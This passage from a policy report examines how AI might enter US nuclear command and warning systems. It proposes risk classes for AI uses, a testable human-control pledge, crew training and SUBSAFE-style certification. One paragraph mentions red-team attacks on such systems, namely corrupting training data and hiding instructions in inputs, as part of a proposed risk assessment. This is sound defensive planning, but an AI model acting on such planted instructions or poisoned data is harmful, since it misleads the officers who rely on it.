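Most of these replies depend on submarines that an enemy cannot find. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in 2016 that American missile submarines "cannot be detected at sea", and there is still no public evidence that anyone can track them continuously. But the 2016 statement was about the technology of that time. AI might help to find the submarines by picking out faint patterns in data from underwater microphones, magnetic sensors and satellites, or by guiding fleets of sea drones.

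An attacker would need to find nearly all of the submarines at sea at about the same time. The United States had at least eight at sea when the Union of Concerned Scientists made its count. If an enemy had a 70 percent chance of finding and sinking each one before it could fire, and those chances were independent, it would destroy all eight about 6 percent of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). The chances probably would not be independent, because a method that revealed one submarine might reveal others of the same design. Because of this risk of common-cause failure, the true figure could be much closer to 70 percent.

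Telling Chinese planners to rely on their submarines would not persuade them to give up launch on warning. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that China keeps one of its six missile submarines at sea and concludes that the sea-based force would probably not survive. It also calculates that no more than two or three Chinese silo-based missiles would survive a first strike, even if China loaded all its new silos over the next decade.

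Better submarine detection would weaken the case for retiring silo missiles more than the case for taking them off alert. A navy would probably need years to develop a reliable way of tracking submarines, and a government that noticed this effort could put its missiles back on alert or build mobile ones. The greater danger is that a government wrongly believes its submarines are exposed, perhaps because its own software overestimates what the enemy can see, and returns to a quick-launch posture.

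### Could better warning buy the time instead?

Christopher Ford, a former American diplomat, wanted to move the debate away from de-alerting. He argued that governments should look for any way to give leaders more time in a crisis. AI could be one of them. A government could use good software to make its existing posture safer, rather than changing the posture to allow for software flaws.

Agahi describes how this might work. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor. Software that looks for unusual readings might have recognised the failing chip at NORAD in 1980.

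Faster analysis could save at most about eight minutes, the time between detection and the president's briefing in Blair's timeline. If software cut that to almost nothing, the president would have about 15 minutes to decide instead of seven. That would be a large improvement, but during those extra minutes the president would have data from only one type of sensor, because ground radars could not yet confirm the detection. Taking the silo-based missiles off alert would add at least half a day to the decision time.

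Podvig objects that a more reliable warning system can be more dangerous, because people are more likely to believe it when it is wrong. The risk depends on the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. If AI halves the number of false alarms but leaders become three times as likely to act on those that remain, the risk rises by half. For the same reason, he opposed helping Russia repair its failing warning network after the Cold War. Russian officers knew that the network had gaps and did not rely on it, but a sudden upgrade would have led them to trust the network more than they should.

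His argument fits the finding that people make more errors with automation that is nearly always right. It doesn't show that bad warning is better overall, since a government that can't see an attack coming may rely on something worse, like Perimeter. Good warning software is most useful to a government that has already given up prompt launch, because it can then help leaders understand what is happening without them having to decide by a deadline.

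### Alert forces in 2026

Neither the United States nor Russia has adopted the remedy. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high operational alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026, just over half of all deployed warheads. Nearly all the warheads on alert were Russian or American. In 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists put the two countries' combined total at roughly 1,800. The counting methods may differ, but the estimates show no sign of a reduction.

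American officials have long objected to the phrase "hair-trigger alert". Blair (2007) called an earlier version of their denial "patently wrong" because about a third of the American and Russian strategic arsenals could launch within minutes. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Officials mean that many safeguards prevent a launch without the president's order, while Blair worried about how little time the president would have to decide whether to give one.

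The Pentagon's current nuclear strategy review may indirectly affect how much time leaders have to decide. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that officials plan to put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can do damage. Russia and China would then have somewhat less reason to fear for their silos, and therefore less reason to launch early. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby considers a regional nuclear conflict a greater danger than a surprise mass strike. The threat of such a strike is the main justification for keeping silo missiles on alert, so his ranking helps the case for taking them off alert, though Colby used it to call for a stronger arsenal of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles.

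Little is public about Russia's procedures. Podvig wrote in 2006 that Moscow did not expect to launch on warning in peacetime, because it might get confirmation from two kinds of sensor only 10 to 17 minutes before impact. Instead, it planned to raise its readiness during a crisis. If that is still true, Russia already practises something like his proposal, and most of the danger comes in the weeks when its forces are on higher alert.

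China is moving toward a posture that would give its leaders less time to decide. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 620 warheads. Most are still in storage, which is a very effective form of de-alerting, but Kristensen (2026) thinks that about 34 might have been on missiles in January, though he stresses the uncertainty. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has everything it needs for a basic version of launch on warning, which Chinese strategists call "early warning counterstrike". Launch on warning is compatible with China's promise of no first use, and the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) warns American officials not to assume that Beijing has abandoned that promise.

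China's approach to false alarms is nearly the opposite of Rautenbach's. According to Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China probably lacks the safeguard of dual phenomenology and prefers technical solutions to political or regulatory ones that might slow its response. They also found optimism that AI can tell a real attack from a false alarm. If they are right, China may come to depend on AI to make a fast posture safe while its warning system is new and it has little experience of the system's faults.

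Rautenbach thought that a change of posture could do more than any other measure to prevent inadvertent use, but that it was very unlikely to be adopted because of domestic political support for America's silo-based missiles, the war in Ukraine and tension over Taiwan. His pessimism has been justified so far. Congress has repeatedly used the annual defence act to stop the Pentagon from lowering the missiles' alert level or keeping fewer than 400 of them, so even a president who wanted to make these changes might need its consent.

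Podvig hoped that poor relations would hinder de-alerting less than treaties, because each government could de-alert alone and benefit immediately. But he conceded in 2005 that the idea lacked strong institutional support, and 21 years later it still lacks that support.

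## How could a nuclear posture review be restructured around AI?

American officials usually make their public case on alert levels in a nuclear posture review. In the 2022 review, the Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" and argued against further de-alerting in the next paragraph, but it did not connect the two. Herbert Lin connects them in the second of his five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. He argues that governments cannot judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without also considering their forces, doctrine and command arrangements.

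A review restructured around AI would settle these matters together. Nobody appears to have published a complete design for one. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with two American partners to draw up a menu of specific measures, and calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) offers five policy options, which followed a February roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The design below combines published proposals like these with new suggestions, and anything without a citation is this report's own synthesis.

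### The parts of a review

The threat assessment in the 2022 review covers rivals' warheads, missiles, cyber weapons and space weapons, but not AI. A new assessment would have to judge what Russian and Chinese AI could do to American forces, and also how likely that AI is to fail, since a false alarm in Beijing could kill Americans. Intelligence agencies would have to estimate how often China's new warning system might raise a false alarm. The government would also have to decide whether it wanted that system to improve, and it probably should, although that would be an unusual position for a Pentagon document.

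The Pentagon's declaratory policy kept open a nuclear response to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. The 2018 review had explicitly included attacks on command and warning systems. An AI-centred review would have to decide whether corrupting the data or software behind those systems counts as such an attack. A nuclear threat might deter hackers, but a learned model that fails by itself can look much like a sabotaged one. The government could promise not to treat a failure of its own AI as an attack until investigators had ruled out an ordinary fault. It could also move the pledge of human control into the declaratory policy. Officials who said that this policy would stay the same, as Elbridge Colby did in 2026, would then be confirming the pledge too.

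The Pentagon stated in 2022 that it could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so. If that is true, it could, without giving up an option it relies on, adopt a rule against launching before impact in response to a warning that machine-learning software has filtered or merged. The rule would take effect only if such software entered the warning chain. Supporters of silo-based missiles might accept this rule more readily than de-alerting because the missiles would stay ready to fire, but that readiness would also let a frightened president ignore the rule.

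For command and control, the 2022 review lists five functions: detecting and assessing attacks, planning, conferences among decision-makers, receiving and carrying out the president's orders, and managing the forces. It then promises "advanced decision support technology" and better warning, without limiting what either may do. An AI-centred review would set rules for the use of AI in each function and specify which of the older, rule-based systems to keep as an independent check. Running old and new systems together is expensive, and the case for switching off the old ones would grow stronger each year that their outputs matched.

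The 2022 review treats survivability as one of the main strengths of American forces but does not discuss whether AI could help an enemy find them. In a new review, the government would have to decide what evidence would convince it that its submarines had become easier to find, and what it would try, such as new patrol areas or decoys, before returning to a quick-launch posture. It would also have to decide how hard to hunt for other countries' submarines and mobile launchers, since better American tracking gives China another reason to launch on warning.

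The arms control chapter of the 2022 review lists "emerging technologies" among the subjects for talks with China. A review centred on AI would have to specify what Washington wanted from those talks and what it would offer in return.

The most useful precedent for an AI-centred review is the oversight of nuclear warheads. For more than 20 years, the secretaries of defence and energy, the directors of the weapons laboratories and the commanders of STRATCOM have assessed each year whether the warheads are safe and reliable. The 2022 review describes no equivalent for software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials regularly report which AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks, and that independent auditors check their practices. An AI-centred review could combine the two ideas by requiring senior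 officials to sign an annual assessment of the AI in nuclear command.

### Sorting the uses of AI

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable agreed that the risks of AI vary greatly with its use. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability at the Joint Staff, ranked the uses in a background paper for the meeting. He considers logistics and maintenance among the safest, and AI that redesigns an attack in real time among the most dangerous. Such a system might, for example, assign another missile to a target after the first one fails.

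Lin offers six criteria for such judgements. A use of AI is less risky if mistakes do little harm, if companies already do something similar, if people have time to review the output, and if they can compare it with a clear right answer. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system works without the AI, and if some independent mechanism can limit the damage from a failure. He does not think these criteria can be combined into a single score, but the more of them a use meets, the more sensible it is.

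Predictive maintenance meets all six criteria. Software that merges satellite and radar data to warn of an attack clearly fails the first. It meets the fourth when used to recognise missiles but not when used to judge intentions. Whether it meets the third and sixth depends on the alert posture, because the same software is much less dangerous when maintenance crews have switched the silo-based missiles to safe. A government that changed its alert posture could therefore put the software in a different class without changing the code.

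The three classes and the officials named below are suggestions. The classes draw on Lin's criteria and Long's ranking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* assigns responsibility to organisations, including the Pentagon's nuclear deterrence policy office and STRATCOM. Naming one person for each use would make it harder for offices to blame each other.

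| Class | Use | Reason | Required evidence | Accountable official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Deciding on a launch, or changing its targets without a new human order | A mistake is irreversible | None would be enough | Secretary of Defense, who certifies that no system can do it |
| Prohibited | Recommending a nuclear strike while an attack warning is unresolved | Nobody has time to check the advice | None at present; lifting the ban would need a new presidential decision | STRATCOM commander |
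| Allowed under conditions | Filtering or merging warning data | Could catch sensor faults, but could also cause a false alarm | Several years alongside the existing system; a separate channel without machine learning | NORAD commander |
| Allowed under conditions | Summarising intelligence for nuclear advisers | Saves time, but may leave out the vital report | Tests for omissions; links to the originals; a label showing what AI wrote | STRATCOM's intelligence director |
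| Allowed under conditions | Drafting war plans in peacetime | Planners have weeks to review them | Planners can justify each option without citing the software | STRATCOM's planning director |
| Allowed under conditions | Routing launch orders | Could get round damaged links, but could also delay or lose an order | Trials on damaged networks; a fixed backup route; separate authentication | STRATCOM's communications director |
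| Routine | Predicting when parts will fail | Mistakes are cheap and soon visible | Ordinary software tests and an error log | Manager of the weapon programme |
| Routine | Looking for security flaws in a copy of the software | Engineers check each flaw before changing anything | Record of confirmed flaws and false reports | System's security officer |

Warning data is the most disputed entry. Long thinks AI's risk of raising a false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of the present, semi-automated system. According to the roundtable's summary, the same use could make accidental error more likely. Neither view is supported by measurements, so the best rule is to run the AI system alongside the present one and allow it only if it does better.

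Software can also change class without anyone deciding that it should. American intelligence analysts already use machine learning to do the first sorting of satellite images, and Long points out that much of the country's nuclear and conventional targeting relies on these images. The Federation of American Scientists proposes "firebreaks" against this drift, which would require an agency to get a new review, new tests and new authorisation before moving a support tool closer to a nuclear decision. Classifying uses instead of products makes such a rule easier to apply, because a model approved to sort images would not be approved to summarise them for the president's advisers.

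### Giving "informing" a testable meaning

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in the association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Part of the problem is the lack of shared definitions, which SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says is holding back common standards. A single government could make progress by defining its own terms.

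To test the "informing" part of the 2022 pledge, an inspector would need to know who the human is, what that person must be able to see, and how often they must be right. This redraft, which is a synthesis, answers the first two and creates a way of measuring the third:

> A named officer will compare every warning of nuclear attack with sensor data that no machine-learning system has selected or altered before the warning goes to the President. If the officer cannot finish in time, the warning will be sent marked as not fully checked. The officer may lower the warning's stated confidence. No AI system will recommend the use of nuclear weapons while a warning is unresolved. The Department will test these officers every year with false and realistic warnings, and will publish whether they met the required standard.

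The requirement that people carry out the president's orders would not change. In the hypothetical pipeline fire, the analyst's approval would satisfy the 2022 pledge, but the redraft would require a named officer to look at the images the model discarded.

| Wording | What it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's draft, 2026: no AI for the decision to launch | AI that detects the attack, assesses it and recommends a response, with nobody checking before the president | A computer that decides to launch |
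| US posture review, 2022: a human for critical "informing and executing" actions | AI that selects all the evidence, if an officer approves the result | A critical step with no person involved |
| US report to the treaty conference, 2026: the same without "critical" | Possibly one officer for the whole warning chain | A warning chain with no person in it |
| The redraft | AI in warning, if an officer can check it against unfiltered data | Unchecked warnings without a label; AI recommendations during an alarm |

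Suppose the Pentagon wanted officers to miss no more than 5 percent of false warnings. By the 3/*n* rule, a group of officers who identified 60 false warnings in a row would meet that standard with 95 percent confidence. If they missed one, they would need about 95 trials in total. The Pentagon would also have to include simulated attacks that the sensor data support, or officers could pass by dismissing every warning. A few hundred trials a year is realistic, unlike the millions needed to prove that the software almost never fails. But the test would measure the officers as a group, so it could miss a weak crew.

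The tests would have to run on separate equipment, because the 1979 NORAD false alarm happened when test data leaked into live displays. Officers would then know they were in an exercise, though not which warnings were false. They would probably be more suspicious than on a normal shift, so their scores would somewhat overstate their usual performance.

The redraft leaves a gap on intelligence summaries, because no officer can read 5,000 reports to find the one a language model left out. The table's conditions for summaries would reduce the risk of such omissions, but they would not give the officer an independent check, as unfiltered sensor data does.

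### How far should the limits reach?

Some governments want to prohibit only AI launch decisions. Such a ban is easy to explain, and most nuclear-armed states would give up little by accepting it. But as Lin points out, a leader could still make the final decision based only on information from an AI system.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose broader limits in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and would ban or tightly limit AI advice on nuclear strategy. They would judge systems by what they do rather than by labels such as "human in the loop", with extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force. That test would cover software for drafting strike options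 but not maintenance software.

Their nuclear proposal is a short part of a paper on autonomous weapons in general, and they don't define "tightly." A complete ban on AI advice would also be hard to enforce when the advisers' own sources use AI. Still, experienced officers support caution. Shanahan thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations, because no model or simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis.

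Lin's five principles lie between a broad ban and broad permission. The first is that people remain the most important part of nuclear command, and the second is to judge AI together with the nuclear posture. The third is that agreements to limit AI are unlikely to work because inspectors cannot easily tell what a computer is doing. The fourth is therefore that governments should restrain themselves, using the six criteria. The fifth is that AI can sometimes strengthen human control. It could, for example, flag worrying changes in the records of people who handle nuclear weapons, or recognise authorised staff by the way they walk.

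The principles are sensible, and the third makes national rules more important. But the principles leave officials a lot of discretion. Lin defends terms such as "meaningful human control", even without firm definitions, because they direct attention to what the human should do. Two honest officials could apply his criteria to the same warning software and disagree about whether to use it. Specifying the evidence in advance, as the table does, would at least give them something to check.

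Supporters of wide use of AI would keep only the launch decision for humans. Chris McGuire expects AI throughout nuclear command, and Robert Peters wants it to help forecast an enemy's reactions. Long describes how this could happen gradually, starting with the Black Book, the American president's binder of reference material for nuclear decisions. Staff could put it on a tablet, then add links to other databases. Later, software could predict what information the president wanted but did not know how to ask for, and eventually it could recommend a course of action. Long finds each step "potentially reasonable", though probably riskier than the last.

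The best place to stop is before software starts guessing what to show the president. Up to that point, the president or an adviser chooses what to look at, and staff can check in advance that the pages are correct. Once the software chooses, it can influence the decision without recommending anything. The redraft bans only recommendations, so it would not prevent this. The Pentagon would need a separate rule that material shown to the president during an alarm must be either fixed in advance or requested by a person.

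The choice between these positions depends largely on whether AI is better than the existing warning system. If it is much better, strict conditions will delay an improvement in safety. If it is worse in unfamiliar situations, wide use could be disastrous before anyone discovers the problem. Since nobody has published the comparison, it makes sense to ban the uses that leave no time for checking and allow each of the others once evidence shows it is an improvement.

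### Is a posture review worth the trouble?

A posture review is a political statement, and presidents can disregard it. In 2022 the Pentagon cancelled a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines, but Arms Control Today reports that the Navy now plans to field one by 2032. Reviews have more effect when they lead to other documents. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) notes that the 2022 review informed the Pentagon's 2024 guidance on using nuclear weapons. A review that included the three classes would achieve little unless it also ordered someone to apply them.

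Publishing details could also help an enemy. If published scores showed that officers missed one false warning in ten, an adversary would learn that deceiving them sometimes works, and Russia and China would have reason to worry about American mistakes. The Pentagon could publish the classes and whether officers passed, and give Congress the scores, sensor details and system names in secret. Rivals would gain little from knowing that somebody checks the original data, and it might reassure them slightly.

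The redrafted pledge does not depend on any particular technology. An officer could compare a warning with unfiltered data whether the software dated from 2022 or 2030. This matters because AI changes faster than posture reviews do. The 2022 review came out about a month before ChatGPT. The evidence for each use would need updating far more often than the pledge, and a new version of a model would need new tests.

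The most immediate problem is that Colby is leading a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal posture review. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on 25 November that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley had urged Pete Hegseth to drop the plans. The strategy's limited nuclear options could increase demand for AI, because planners in a regional war might have to prepare new strikes quickly as targets moved. Long thinks AI could help, but warns that producing options faster may cause difficulties for the people choosing among them.

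### Other instruments

A classified strategy could name systems and set the exact test scores they must meet. Officials could write it without a formal review, and perhaps already have. But the public and other governments would not know whether it contained any limits, and an administration could relax them without explaining why.

The president's guidance on nuclear employment has more direct authority, because STRATCOM must write its war plans to follow it. The redrafted pledge could go into it almost unchanged, with a public summary like the one the Pentagon released in 2024. But the guidance mainly covers how the country would use its weapons, so it might not govern an Air Force office buying warning software. The secretary of defence would need to issue a matching order to the people who buy and test equipment.

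Legislation lasts longest and suits short prohibitions and reporting duties, but Congress would struggle to keep technical standards up to date. The nearest opportunity is the defence act for fiscal 2027. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges lawmakers to include robust limits on military AI in the act, and the Senate committee's draft already includes a ban on AI launch decisions. Congress could also require an annual AI annex listing every use of AI in nuclear command, with its class, test results, any changes since the previous year and the official responsible.

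The annex could be added to an existing annual briefing. Under Chapter 24 of Title 10 of the US Code, the secretary of defence must brief the congressional defence committees by 15 March each year on nuclear employment strategy, plans and options. An annex to that briefing could keep up with AI far better than a review every four years. But it could also become a formality, with officials copying out last year's list. It would also miss any AI that reached nuclear advisers through conventional systems unless somebody traced those connections. Independent auditors would help with both problems.

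Congress could enact the launch ban and require the annex, the president could put the redrafted pledge into the employment guidance, and the Pentagon could update the three classes every year. None of these steps has to wait for a posture review. But they would not include a public explanation of how alert levels, submarines, diplomacy and software fit together, and a review is still the best place for that.

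Other governments would have to adapt the idea to their own documents. Britain could publish its classes of AI use with its next defence review. A French president could define "informing" in a speech on deterrence and leave the detailed table to the defence ministry. China could use a white paper, and could begin by stating whether its "relevant weapons systems" include the computers that warn of an attack.

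## What can training, certification and independent reviews do?

A new nuclear posture needs a president's backing and sometimes a vote in Congress. A defence secretary could order better training for warning crews, refuse to approve software or invite outsiders to look for faults without that backing or a vote. None of these steps has to wait for better AI. A certifying official can keep a system out of service, but an instructor or an outside panel usually can't.

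### Training crews to doubt the machine

People who operate highly automated systems need more training than other operators, because they must notice the rare cases when the machine is wrong. The usual example of success is Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, which tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. Paul Scharre, who has compared Aegis crews with Patriot missile crews, reports that a ship's officers decide in advance which targets Aegis may engage by itself, and that crews respect the automation but still use their own judgement. The Patriot units that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had a culture of trusting the system without question.

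But the USS *Vincennes* was also an Aegis ship, and in 1988 its crew overruled a correct identification and shot down an airliner. Scharre was describing crews trained decades later, so the Navy may have learned from the disaster. Still, a general habit of doubting the machine would not have saved the airliner. Training should therefore include simulated attacks as well as false alarms, as the yearly tests in the redrafted pledge do.

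Instructors would also show officers the conditions in which the software fails, such as a damaged sensor or an unfamiliar missile, and have them practise working without it. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) recommends that warning systems keep working if the AI fails, which is possible only if crews still know how to do the job without it. The Federation of American Scientists wants operators tested when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short lecture on AI would not replace this training.

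Nobody appears to have published a trial of such training on missile-warning crews. Instructors also have little power over the software. If a third of the officers miss a planted error, the instructor can retrain them, but someone else has to decide whether the software is too misleading to use. The scores would matter more if they went to the official who approved the software and a bad result suspended the approval.

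### What the Navy changed after the *Thresher*

Several people can withhold approval in SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy set it up after the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by the officer in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, reconstructs what probably happened. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. Of those tested, 14 percent were substandard, which suggests the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. At least one joint probably failed, salt spray shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have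 emptied the ballast tanks.

The Navy thus had evidence of the defect before the dive, but no rule that kept the submarine in port until someone had dealt with it. SUBSAFE supplies that rule, in these steps:

1. Engineers draw a boundary around the parts that keep water out or bring the submarine back to the surface. The programme applies only to those parts.
2. The Navy writes the safety requirements into building and repair contracts, and only organisations it has approved may do the work.
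3. Workers record and sign for each job, including test results. The Navy keeps these records, which it calls "objective quality evidence", for the life of the submarine. It will not certify work without them, however good the work is.
4. Auditors inspect the submarine and a sample of the records. Other auditors examine the shipyards and contractors themselves.
5. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official. Representatives of the engineers who set the standards and of a separate safety office must be in the room and agree. Any of them can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem.
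6. If the official approves, the submarine goes on sea trials. A second review follows before it may operate without restrictions.
7. Anyone who later works on a part inside the boundary must document the job and restore the part to its certified condition. Crews and shipyards also repeat key inspections on a fixed schedule.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the USS *Scorpion*, in 1968 with 99 people aboard. The *Scorpion* was not certified, and the Navy believes SUBSAFE would not have prevented its loss. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, reports that the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

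The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because 13 of the 16 losses came before the end of the Second World War, when submarines were cruder. In the 18 years after the war, the Navy lost three, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, so the improvement is almost certainly not due to chance. But SUBSAFE may not account for all of it, since designs and navigation also improved and there was no similar fleet without the programme to compare it with.

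The programme has also had failures. Audits in the mid-1980s found complacency after years of success, and people had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had set up the separate safety office in 1985 to tighten compliance. *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015), a presentation by the office's deputy director, describes a supplier that falsified its material records and whose owner went to jail for it. Another supplier delivered an alloy that was weak at one end but had passed its chemical test, because the samples were taken too far from that end. Testing a warning model only on the simulator used to train it would be the same mistake.

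### Would SUBSAFE work for software?

SUBSAFE has a narrower task than a certifier of warning software would have. Sullivan told Congress that the programme did not cover whether a submarine could carry out its mission. When in doubt, the Navy can keep submarines in port or limit their depth, as it did with the whole fleet after the *Thresher* sank. A warning system has to detect real attacks as well as avoid false alarms, and a commander can't switch it off for a year while inspectors examine it.

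Engineers can measure a pipe joint against a known standard and expect it to stay much the same until someone works on it or it corrodes. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, cautioned in 2007 that such methods of checking physical products do not carry over simply to software. The difficulty is greater for a learned model that engineers keep retraining. This comparison is illustrative:

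| SUBSAFE | Equivalent for a warning model | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary around the parts that prevent or control flooding | Boundary around all software that can change what officers see of an attack | Intelligence tools outside nuclear command also shape the picture |
| Signed record of every job | Record of the training data, model version, tests and known errors | A complete record says little about cases nobody tested |
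| New checks after work inside the boundary | New approval after every retraining or change of data source | One update may require testing the whole model again |
| Scheduled inspections | Regular tests with new missile types, broken sensors and decoys | Nobody knows how fast the model's accuracy declines as conditions change |
| Separate engineering and safety offices that can stop certification | The same, with AI specialists in both | Few people understand both AI and nuclear operations |

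The Navy's programme for electronic steering is a better precedent than the one for hulls. On newer submarines, computers process the commands that move the control surfaces, and a software error could drive the submarine into a dive. In 2004 the Navy issued a separate manual for these systems, which aims to ensure that safety-critical electronics and software neither cause an accident nor prevent a recovery. Schaffer lists as recent lessons that humans are still in the loop and that the computer's behaviour drives their response. The precedent is limited, though, because steering software has a well-defined job and crews find out every day whether it works.

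Other organisations have tried to learn from SUBSAFE. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) lists the Navy's method of checking compliance among the ideas to consider. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up six weeks later, too soon to judge whether the method would have worked at NASA.

SUBSAFE's division of authority is the feature that transfers best to AI. In SUBSAFE, the manager responsible for the schedule cannot overrule the engineers or the safety office, whereas the monthly board in Hegseth's AI strategy can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. An AI version of SUBSAFE would need a statute to protect it, because otherwise the board could waive the certification requirement.

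### The certification rules that already exist

American nuclear forces have several layers of certification, most of them written for hardware. The Pentagon's nuclear surety standards require measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, prevent unauthorised or inadvertent arming and launch, and keep the weapons secure. If a president ordered a strike because of a false warning, the launch could still meet all these requirements because the order would be valid. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* requires the agency that maintains the warheads to tell Congress how it recertifies each type and what might stop it from doing so.

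STRATCOM has separate rules for operational tests, which show how weapons and crews perform under realistic conditions. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2020 instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom of information law. The instruction requires the Air Force and Navy to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry out every step in time. If possible, test flights begin with a practice order to exercise the whole chain from message to launch. Radio links between command aircraft and missile silos are rated green if they work 99 percent of the time and red if they work less than 96 percent of the time.

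These figures cover only what happens after the order goes out, so they show whether crews will obey a valid order but not whether the warning behind it was true. STRATCOM may have other rules for warning software that are not public. But since it already scores crews on prompt execution, it would have little reason to object to scoring warning officers on false alarms too.

The 2020 rules fit learned models badly. Follow-on tests measure decline since the previous year, which suits a missile that ages slowly, but a model can change overnight when engineers retrain it. Hayes finds that the instruction lacks measures for the reliability of AI algorithms, the quality of software or operations under cyberattack. A service that can't run enough tests can ask STRATCOM for a waiver by describing the risk and its plan to reduce that risk. This is reasonable for expensive missile flights, but for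 a warning model it could let the command that wants the software excuse the shortage of evidence.

A certificate for a learned model would have to specify the exact version, the data it receives and the task it may perform, and it would lapse when any of these changed. If an urgent security fix required a new version, crews would return to the older rule-based software until testers had approved the fix. Such rules may soon be needed. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify threats.

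The present command system is opaque too, as defenders of AI could point out. General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with his forces once in 27 months, but "I really can't effectively explain that to you", because engineers had built the system about 50 years earlier along many different pathways. His confidence rested on a long operating record, which a new model lacks.

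### A risk assessment, and who would run it

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear command and warhead maintenance. The Pentagon's policy and nuclear deterrence offices would write it with STRATCOM, DARPA (which funds advanced military research) and the National Nuclear Security Administration (which maintains the warheads). STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then carry it out.

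The assessment would have three parts. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts, using realistic and, if necessary, secret data, because public benchmarks may not resemble the model's actual job. They would also watch real operators use the model to see whether they rely on it too much. Finally, specialists would attack the system, for example by corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in its inputs, and record how the software and its operators respond.

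DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior defence and energy officials approve military requirements and settle trade-offs between weapons programmes. No current member of the council works mainly on AI. The two offices could attend a subcommittee, which the council can create by itself, or become full members, which would probably require amending the law that lists the council's members. In 2022, members of the U.S. Congress proposed changing the council by amending that law.

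The tests are well chosen, and a seat on the council would bring in AI specialists before engineers have fixed the requirements. But the proposal gives nobody a clear power to refuse. The assessors would make sure officials had completed and understood an assessment, and the officials could then go ahead anyway. The choice of assessors is also awkward, because STRATCOM wants the decision-support tools and the AI office has been under Hegseth's order since January 2026 to deliver new models fast. The proposal predates that order and was made when General Cotton still led STRATCOM. It would now be safer to give the final decision to an official who is not judged on how quickly the software enters service.

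### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent review of how nuclear systems could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The term "fail-safe" dates to at least 1958, when the US Air Force used it for bombers that would take off on a warning but not continue to their targets without a further order. Unlike a certifier, who examines one system at a time, a fail-safe review can assess how many systems would fail together.

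Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, a brief for the European Leadership Network, finds that only the United States is known to have carried out such reviews. The first ran from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, after Senator Sam Nunn pressed for it. Nunn now co-chairs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), whose *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how her committee tried to stay independent by hearing from experts outside government, having teams challenge its conclusions and taking account of dissent.

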